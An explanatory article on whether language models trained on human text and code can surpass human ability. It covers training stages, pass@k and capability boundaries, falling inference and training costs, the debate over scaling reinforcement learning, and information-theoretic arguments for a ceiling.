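# Can AI models trained on human code and data exceed human ability?

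## How are these models trained, and what would it mean to exceed their makers?

Large language models are computer programs that write text, including working code, by predicting one small piece after another. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build them by running an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, through a network of adjustable numbers (the model's parameters) and nudging those numbers to improve the predictions. The finished models can draft contracts, fix bugs and prove theorems. Since they start from human writing, one question is whether they can do things the humans behind them could not, or only what people could already do, faster and at a lower price.

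Current models go through several stages of training, and only some of them consist of imitating people. Exceeding human ability can mean anything from writing a better essay than most people to solving a problem that nobody could ever have solved.

### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, the builders cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given the code `def add(a, b): return a +`, a decent model puts nearly all its probability on `b`. Nobody has to label anything because the right answer is the next token in the text, which is why a Vassar College lecture (2025) calls the method self-supervised.

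The score for each prediction, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text of N tokens, the builders average it over all the predictions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and x with a subscript for a token at a given place. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* does the same in one line of Python:

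`loss = np.mean(-np.log(output[y]))`

The variable `y` holds the text shifted by one place. For "not all heroes wear capes", the model predicts "all" from "not", then "heroes" from "not all", and so on, which makes four predictions from five words.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a medical example. A report describes a patient who has become confused and shaky, and the next word will describe the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to all other words. The next word is "normal", so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been about 0.36. The training program shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made "normal" more likely, then moves on to the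 next token.

Trillions of such steps produce a base model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 190,000 years to read that much text.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the writers of the data would have continued the text in each way. A base model is therefore, fairly literally, an imitator of everyone who wrote the data, including experts and cranks. But training a model to predict the next token does not by itself prevent it from doing anything cleverer. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing a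 sum is not thinking about reproduction, so what a process selects for is separate from what goes on inside the thing it produces. This rebuts one argument for a ceiling on a model's ability, but does not show that there is no ceiling.

### Sampling and temperature

To get text out of a model, a program has to pick a token from the probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. It can always take the likeliest token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature moves between the two. A University of Washington lecture gives the formula, in which z(w) is the model's raw score for token w and T is the temperature:

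$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{z(w')/T}}$$

At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. In the medical example, if we treat the remaining 10 percent as a single word, the split of 70, 20 and 10 becomes about 91, 7 and 2 at T = 0.5, and flattens to about 52, 28 and 20 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program always picks "elevated".

Temperature affects a model's score without changing what the model has learned. Any setting above zero also lets repeated attempts at the same problem produce different answers, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

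### What happens after pretraining

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since the web has many lists of questions. Builders therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, a much smaller set of requests with good answers, using the same loss as before. These demonstrations no longer come only from people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose fine-tuning data include long step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Companies also collect human ratings of a model's answers and train it towards the ones people prefer. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people employed to give such ratings in the tens of thousands.

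Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works differently, because it needs no example answer to copy. The model writes an answer y to a problem x, and an automatic check returns a reward R(x, y). The check might compare a final number with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

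$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The symbol π stands for the model's distribution over answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way of pursuing this objective, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two passing attempts score +1.73 and the six failing ones −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model gets no training signal from that problem.

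Any output that passes the check now counts as a success, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

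The last relevant stage is distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the single model had generated. In this stage, the *DeepSeek-V4* models therefore learned directly from other models.

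Models are no longer trained only to imitate text from the web, though imitation can still take up most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model and on two shorter stages that extend pretraining, then about 9 days on everything afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, states that at the largest laboratories the later stages had started to match and overtake pretraining in computation over the previous year. It gives no figures, so the size of the shift is unknown.

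### Two kinds of maker

A model's makers could be the people who built it, who number in the thousands at most, or the people who wrote its data, who include a large share of everyone who has published online.

Computer programs have been outperforming their makers for decades. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, played far better chess than any of its programmers. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, is a more relevant example because it surpassed the people whose games it was trained on. It learned Go from a large library of human games and from games against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

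Language models often exceed their makers under one of the two meanings but not the other. A model may have far more medical knowledge than any engineer at the company that built it, but all of that knowledge may come from doctors' textbooks. It may also write better code than almost everyone whose code it learned from, but still program less well than the few hundred specialists who work on it.

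Not all training data comes from humans. A commenter in the online discussion *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that it can contain the output of processes with superhuman abilities, such as chess engines. A model that learned superhuman chess from those records would play better than every human who contributed to its data, without exceeding its sources.

### What "exceed" can mean

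In the weakest sense, a model exceeds its makers if it beats the average contributor to its training data. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale that ranks AI systems by whether they reach the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or outperform all humans. It put the language models of the time at or above the 50th percentile for short essays and simple coding, which few people dispute.

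A stronger claim is that a model can beat the best contributor to its training data at a given task. AlphaGo did this at Go, but it also practiced against itself, so imitation alone doesn't explain its success. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed the top human players after three days. The question is settled for board games, but whether a language model can surpass its best contributors by imitation alone is disputed.

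A model can also be good at more fields than any one person, without being the best at any of them. Silver and Sutton note that a single language model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illnesses and summarise legal documents. Few people could do all four passably. But *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared models up to GPT-5 with the range of mental abilities that psychologists measure in people, and found the models narrower overall than a well-educated adult, though far better on some tasks. Whether models are broader than people therefore depends on whether one counts subjects, where models are far ahead, or mental abilities.

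AI has also been applied to problems that every expert who tried had failed to solve. Among the results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof from AI runs at OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. People disagree about what the proof is evidence of. The model may have had better ideas than the experts, or it may have searched more persistently through ideas they already had.

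The most demanding meaning of exceeding human ability is solving problems that people could not solve with any amount of time. There is no agreed example of this. The nearest candidate may be AlphaZero, a later game-playing program from the same company, which found strategies in chess and Go that were new to human players after centuries of play. But players later studied and adopted those strategies, so they were not beyond human understanding, and people might have found them on their own with another few centuries of play.

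No one can test a standard that allows "any amount of time." Genewein and colleagues offer a finite substitute. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The technology is limited to 2010 so that the hypothetical experts can't build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. Whether language models are on a path to that standard is perhaps the most contested question in the subject.

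### Two theses

Some people argue that a model can exceed the humans it learned from. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares the model to a student who learns a teacher's methods, applies them with fewer mistakes and combines them in ways the teacher never thought of. Training strengthens whatever works, whether or not a human ever used it. Predicting what a person will write can also be harder than writing it. This argument is about what is possible in principle, and the page concedes that the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet".

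Silver and Sutton also expect superhuman systems, but doubt that imitation will produce them, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data. They argue that human ratings do not fix this, because a system that depends on a rater's opinion cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. To discover such strategies, a system has to learn from the consequences of its actions, such as whether a proof is valid or an experiment works.

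The rival view is that a model can only reproduce its sources more easily. Farrell and colleagues class large models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies for reorganising what people have already produced. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of those colleagues, describes language models elsewhere as a new form of information retrieval. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, he and Henry Farrell add a statistical reason. They argue that training a model to perform well on average makes it perform worse in rare situations, and therefore in anything genuinely new.

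The 2025 article also makes the large concession that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual can see. The two camps disagree partly about whether to compare a model with one expert or with all human writing. A model could easily outperform one expert while adding little to what humans have already written.

Genewein and colleagues make the clearest case for a limit with a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier. Models absorb concepts such as force and causality ready-made from human text. If they cannot form new concepts of that kind, any superhuman ability they have comes only from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as many tokens, but with only the science from before Newton, and judge it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity by reasoning.

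That seems right, but it proves less than it appears to, because no reader of those same books would have got to general relativity either. Getting there took many people more than two centuries of further work and measurement. The thought experiment compares one model with a civilisation, which is close to the most demanding standard possible.

The fluid-flow proof refutes the crude version of the rival thesis, that a model can only reproduce what somebody already wrote. The proof is still consistent with a more careful version, that the result is new but the model contributed speed, memory and patience, so enough mathematicians with enough time would have reached it by the same steps.

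## How can new ability be told apart from lower cost?

A higher test score does not show what kind of progress a model has made. If its accuracy rises from 30 to 60 percent, it may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* to argue that researchers should give a model many attempts at each problem instead of one.

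### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. To estimate it, a researcher runs the model n times on a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number of correct answers, c:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 64 attempts, two of them correct, pass@8 is 1 − (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), or about 24 percent. A more obvious method uses the observed success rate of 2 in 64 to compute 1 − (62/64)⁸, which gives 22 percent, but its estimates are too low on average. The formula above, which Zhai and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and others, is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

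At k = 1 the measure shows how reliable a model is. As k grows, it shows whether the model can ever get the answer. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once if it has unlimited attempts:

$$\mathcal{B}_T(\pi)=\left\{q:\lim_{k\to\infty}\text{pass@}(k,T)(q,\pi)>0\right\}$$

Here π is the model, q is a problem and T is the number of rounds in which the model may use a tool, such as a search engine. The notation includes T because extra attempts can't always make up for missing rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. With only one search per attempt, it has to guess one of the two facts every time.

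Training produces "capability expansion" if the trained model's boundary contains at least one problem outside the original model's. If both models can solve a problem but the trained model has the higher pass@1, training has improved efficiency on that problem. One round of training can do both, and it can also leave the model unable to solve some problems that the original could.

Taken literally, though, this boundary includes almost everything. A model that samples at a temperature above zero, even an untrained one, gives every token some probability, so it has some chance of producing any finite text, including a proof of any provable theorem. Researchers can only run a limited number of attempts, so the boundary they measure always depends on that number. Zhai and colleagues ran 64 per problem, and a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 53 percent chance of failing all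 64.

### What a budget buys

Suppose that each attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds with probability p. With B dollars to spend, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{B/0.10}\approx 1-e^{-pB/0.10}$$

If the model succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 tries cost $100 and have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a trillion tries, one success costs about $100 billion on average.

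| Success rate per attempt | Average cost of one success | Chance of success with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | $100 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on some problem from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 1,000. By the definition above, this is only an efficiency improvement, because the old model would eventually have solved the problem. But hardly anyone would pay $100 billion for one answer, so in practice an efficiency gain this large is also a capability gain. It makes more sense to ask what a model can do at a price someone would pay than what it could do with unlimited attempts.

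When successes are rare, only the ratio of success rate to price matters, so making attempts cheaper has the same effect as making them more likely to succeed. If the price of an attempt fell tenfold every year and nothing else changed, the $100 billion answer would cost $100 after nine years.

All of this depends on being able to recognise the right answer. A proof checker can pick out the one valid proof from 1,000 attempts. But if the question is whether a company should enter a new market, 1,000 answers that include one good one are close to worthless, and taking the most common answer would probably select a bad one. Checking can also cost more than the attempts. If an expert charges $10 to read each answer, the $100 search costs $10,100. A high pass@k is also meaningless on some tests. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94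 percent of the time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability from efficiency in an economic model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is its output per unit of computation on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. Greater efficiency speeds up only the tasks that AI can already do, and people must still do the rest. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity could always make up for quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

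That does seem implausible, but I think mostly because of the checking problem.

A large enough group of students might well include one who comes up with the right idea, but someone would still have to identify it, and most research has no equivalent of a proof checker to help with that.

### The price of a fixed score

Several groups have measured how fast the price of a given level of performance is falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest available prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test to get the cost of running it. They then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since buyers would have little reason to choose the others.

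On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rests on only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. The summary figure is a fall by a factor of five to ten a year.

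Some of that fall comes from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so nobody can charge much above cost. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30 percent a year. The remaining fall is about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. This result depends heavily on tracking the lowest price for a given score. Across all the open-weight models in their data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before the hardware adjustment, and the uncertainty interval includes no fall at all.

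In the same data, some of the rise in scores came with higher spending. Among the best-value models, a score of 50 percent on GPQA Diamond would have risen to about 79 percent a year later, but only to about 66 percent with the cost of the test held fixed. The smaller rise is roughly half the progress on the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use. The effect of holding cost fixed was much smaller for mathematics and programming. It also disappears among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, though seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

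Newer data suggest an even faster fall. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The method tracks the cheapest way to reach that score at each point in time, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Their example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025. By mid-2026 the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, which Tabarrok (2026) calculates as a fall of about 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This example is far from typical, since the price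 would have fallen only about 40-fold in that time at the average rate.

The fall has also slowed. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the Epoch report, the rate went from 66 percent a quarter at first to 32 percent after two years, or from about 75-fold a year to just under fivefold. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Epoch also acknowledges companies can tune models to particular tests without a matching improvement in real work.

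Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an ability scale built from thousands of test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. This price fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when better models joined Zhu's index at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Existing models got only about 7 percent cheaper a year, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

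Zhu and Roodman measured different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models that few careful buyers would choose, and measures price per token, regardless of how many tokens a task takes. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of a finished answer. Someone who switches to the best deal every few months saves about as much as Roodman found, while someone who stays with the same model saves almost nothing. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models in the Epoch study's cost frontier, too few to test the Epoch result.

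Token prices alone are a poor guide to how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the price of input tokens fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, or only about twofold a year. The rest of the saving comes from using fewer tokens to get the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total bill fell only about threefold over those eight months.

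Prices can also fall for purely commercial reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Such a cut makes input five times cheaper without changing what the model can do on a given attempt.

### Cheaper training

Training has also become more efficient. Researchers describe this with effective compute, the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, a training run of 10²⁵ operations produces as good a model as 2 × 10²⁵ operations did under the old method. A company can then match last year's model for half the money, which is an efficiency gain, or build a better model for the same money, which may be a capability gain.

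Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates of how fast this efficiency improves and found that their error bars ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The uncertainty is large partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so each trend rests on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison over a year would give an implausible improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

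Another difficulty is that some methods help more as training runs get larger. Before 2017, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM, which the Transformer then replaced. In small experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, the total gain would exceed 20,000-fold. The exact figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

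Some of what looks like software progress may depend on buying more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world in which companies adopt the Transformer in 2018 and invent nothing afterwards, but keep building larger models. The usual statistics would show methods improving for years, but only because the Transformer gives a larger benefit in larger models.

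Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. Ho notes that a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would compound to a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that their designs are not different enough to explain it. The training data changed far more, from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and material written by other models.

A small modern model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. Although the total saving is measured, this breakdown is a guess by an author who admits to having no experience of training language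 models.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of these estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an existing model's performance. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that anyone can build, and it can be much faster or slower than catch-up progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives one of the highest catch-up estimates. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line over time through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The weighted average of these trends is a 60-fold reduction in computation per year, and the median is 16-fold. The author's overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

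Distillation is a large part of why catching up takes so little computation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a model called BERT and needed only 3 percent of the computation used to train it. That figure excludes the computation for BERT itself, which had to be trained first. Distillation from existing models makes known abilities cheaper, but it does not by itself let a company that has reached the limit of its computation build something better than its best model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. As the largest models improve, their small copies improve too, and reach levels of performance that once required a large model.

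This seems likely, though nobody has measured distillation's share directly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports a finding that fits this: 2026's budget models match the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most tests of professional and agentic work. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the saving on unfamiliar work may be smaller.

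The best models have also improved quickly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 two years later. But the index does not account for cost, and a higher score may reflect better methods, more training or more computation per answer.

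### Does reinforcement learning buy ability or longer answers?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of the recent gains came from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made models somewhat better at a fixed reasoning length, but it also taught them to use much longer reasoning well, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use of the model, whereas a company pays for training only once.

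Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from computation per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In a later chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent, which fits this estimate.

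Such inefficient training was still worth the money while it made up a tiny part of the total cost. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that the remaining gains would come mostly from giving models more time rather than more intelligence.

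In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that spending more computation on each answer often works better than more reinforcement learning for problems a model can already solve that way, and that harder tasks usually need longer answers. But it points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

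Epoch also objects that the extra cost of longer answers is temporary. If a model could first do a complex job for $50,000, and prices fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's own comparisons support this, since o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two tests.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues support both sides of this exchange. While the cost of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-setting model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. People who can wait a year or two for a result therefore pay far less than the prices Ord describes, which apply to those who want it first. Ord's forecast has held up less well than his account of the costs, because frontier scores kept rising at about the same pace for at least another 11 months, though Epoch's index cannot show how much of that rise came from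 reinforcement learning.

Ord's distinction between time and intelligence is also less clear than it sounds. A thousand short attempts cannot replace one long derivation in which each step uses the one before, just as repeated single searches cannot replace a second search that depends on the first. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation per answer. If so, longer answers are part of how models gain new abilities, and they cost money. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

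## Is there a proof in principle that a model cannot exceed its data?

Neither of the two usual arguments for an unavoidable ceiling proves that a model trained on human writing can't exceed the people it learned from. One argument is that a perfect imitator of human writers would write only as well as they do. The other relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the source the data came from. The theorem is correct, and it does put some things out of a model's reach.

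### The perfect imitator

The imitation argument has three premises: pretraining rewards a model for matching its data, enough pretraining produces a match, and a model that matches human writing writes no better than humans do.

The first premise is true, since the average loss is lowest for an exact match, and a standard identity shows why. If Q is the distribution of human text and P is the model's distribution, the average loss is

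$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\left[-\log P(X)\right]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

Suppose the writers on a website get a certain sum right 90 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 10 percent. A model that assigns the two answers those probabilities has an average loss of 0.33, while a model that puts 99 percent on the right answer has an average loss of 0.47. Pretraining would push the second model back towards 90 percent, even though it is better at arithmetic. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the resulting base model makes the mistake as often as the writers did. A program that always took the model's most likely answer would get the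 sum right every time (the transcendence theorems in the next section cover when this works).

Chess illustrates the worry. Suppose a model is trained only on games between humans, using every recorded one, to predict what a player like Magnus Carlsen will do next. It would need a very good understanding of chess as humans play it, but a dedicated chess engine would still easily beat it.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

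Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the third premise with the example of a web page on which each row gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the row "8051, 83, 97" picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that processes the row from left to right gets 8051 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest. With primes of several hundred digits, a laptop can do the multiplication almost instantly, while a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to reverse it. A model that predicted this page perfectly would be far better at factoring than the page's author.

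Scientific papers have the same property. Researchers get their results by running an experiment and writing down what happened, not by deduction. A model that could predict those numbers from the methods section would have to understand the subject better than the researchers did before the experiment. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories, whose writers only had to report the day's events, and text that somebody polished for days, which the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes a lot of knowledge about that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill.

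If a perfect model wrote a page of products of primes, each followed by its factors, the page would be no more impressive than the human original. But the same probabilities determine how the model continues text that a user starts, so if a user gave it a 600-digit product, it would continue with the factors. A model that exactly matched human text would therefore have superhuman abilities, which a user could reach by supplying the hard problem as the start of the text.

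Someone made a similar point about chess in the discussion of the post. Some game records state the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor that reads "White wins" should continue with moves that lead to a win for White. This probably helps only to a limited extent, since White often wins games between humans because Black blunders, and the model would learn to predict the blunders too.

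### What the difficulty of the task leaves open

The ceiling argument and Yudkowsky's reply are both about a perfect predictor, which nobody has built or will build. The second premise, that enough pretraining produces a match, is false for lists of products of very large primes, and this weakens both arguments.

If a model is far from perfect at a task, the difficulty of doing the task perfectly is very weak evidence of what the model has learned. One commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player can win a third of the rounds by picking at random, without knowing any cryptography.

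Another reply is that a model with limited resources improves wherever it can reduce the loss most easily. Trying to predict a person's random slips would be about as useful as trying to predict lottery numbers. The easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the reasoning that leads to them. A limited predictor might therefore end up thinking a lot like its sources, which Yudkowsky concluded would be surprising.

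Commenters also disputed the post's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. They argued that human brains predict what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit on difficulty either. A physicist analysing particle collider data is, in a sense, working on a difficult version of it. Yudkowsky answered that he wrote the post to reply to people who say that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text, not to compare the two tasks in the abstract. The post is right on that narrower point, because training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level.

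Predicting text well is also different from writing it well. During pretraining, a model reads text that people wrote, but when it writes a long answer, it reads its own earlier words, including any mistakes. If each of 500 steps had a 1 percent chance of ruining the answer, the whole answer would be right 0.7 percent of the time. This assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Like people, a model can learn to notice its mistakes and go back to correct them, particularly through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where it practises on its own text.

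One way to test where a model's useful reasoning comes from is to compare two kinds of forecast. The model can predict an event's outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the event through step by step. If the step-by-step forecasts are better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, and if the direct forecasts are better, the model has picked up something that people don't write down. A single model could easily do both on different tasks, and no argument about the loss function can show how much it does of each.

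### What the data-processing inequality rules out

The second argument for a ceiling uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as a chain, X → Y → Z. Then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Suppose a key is in one of eight drawers, numbered 1 to 8, each equally likely. The drawer is X, and the uncertainty about it is 3 bits. A note, Y, narrows this to drawers 1 to 4, which gives 1 bit of information. Z is whatever a reader works out from the note. However clever the reader, Z contains at most 1 bit about the drawer, and the best possible guess is right a quarter of the time.

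Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the short proof. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

Z depends on X only through Y, so it adds no information about X once Y is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

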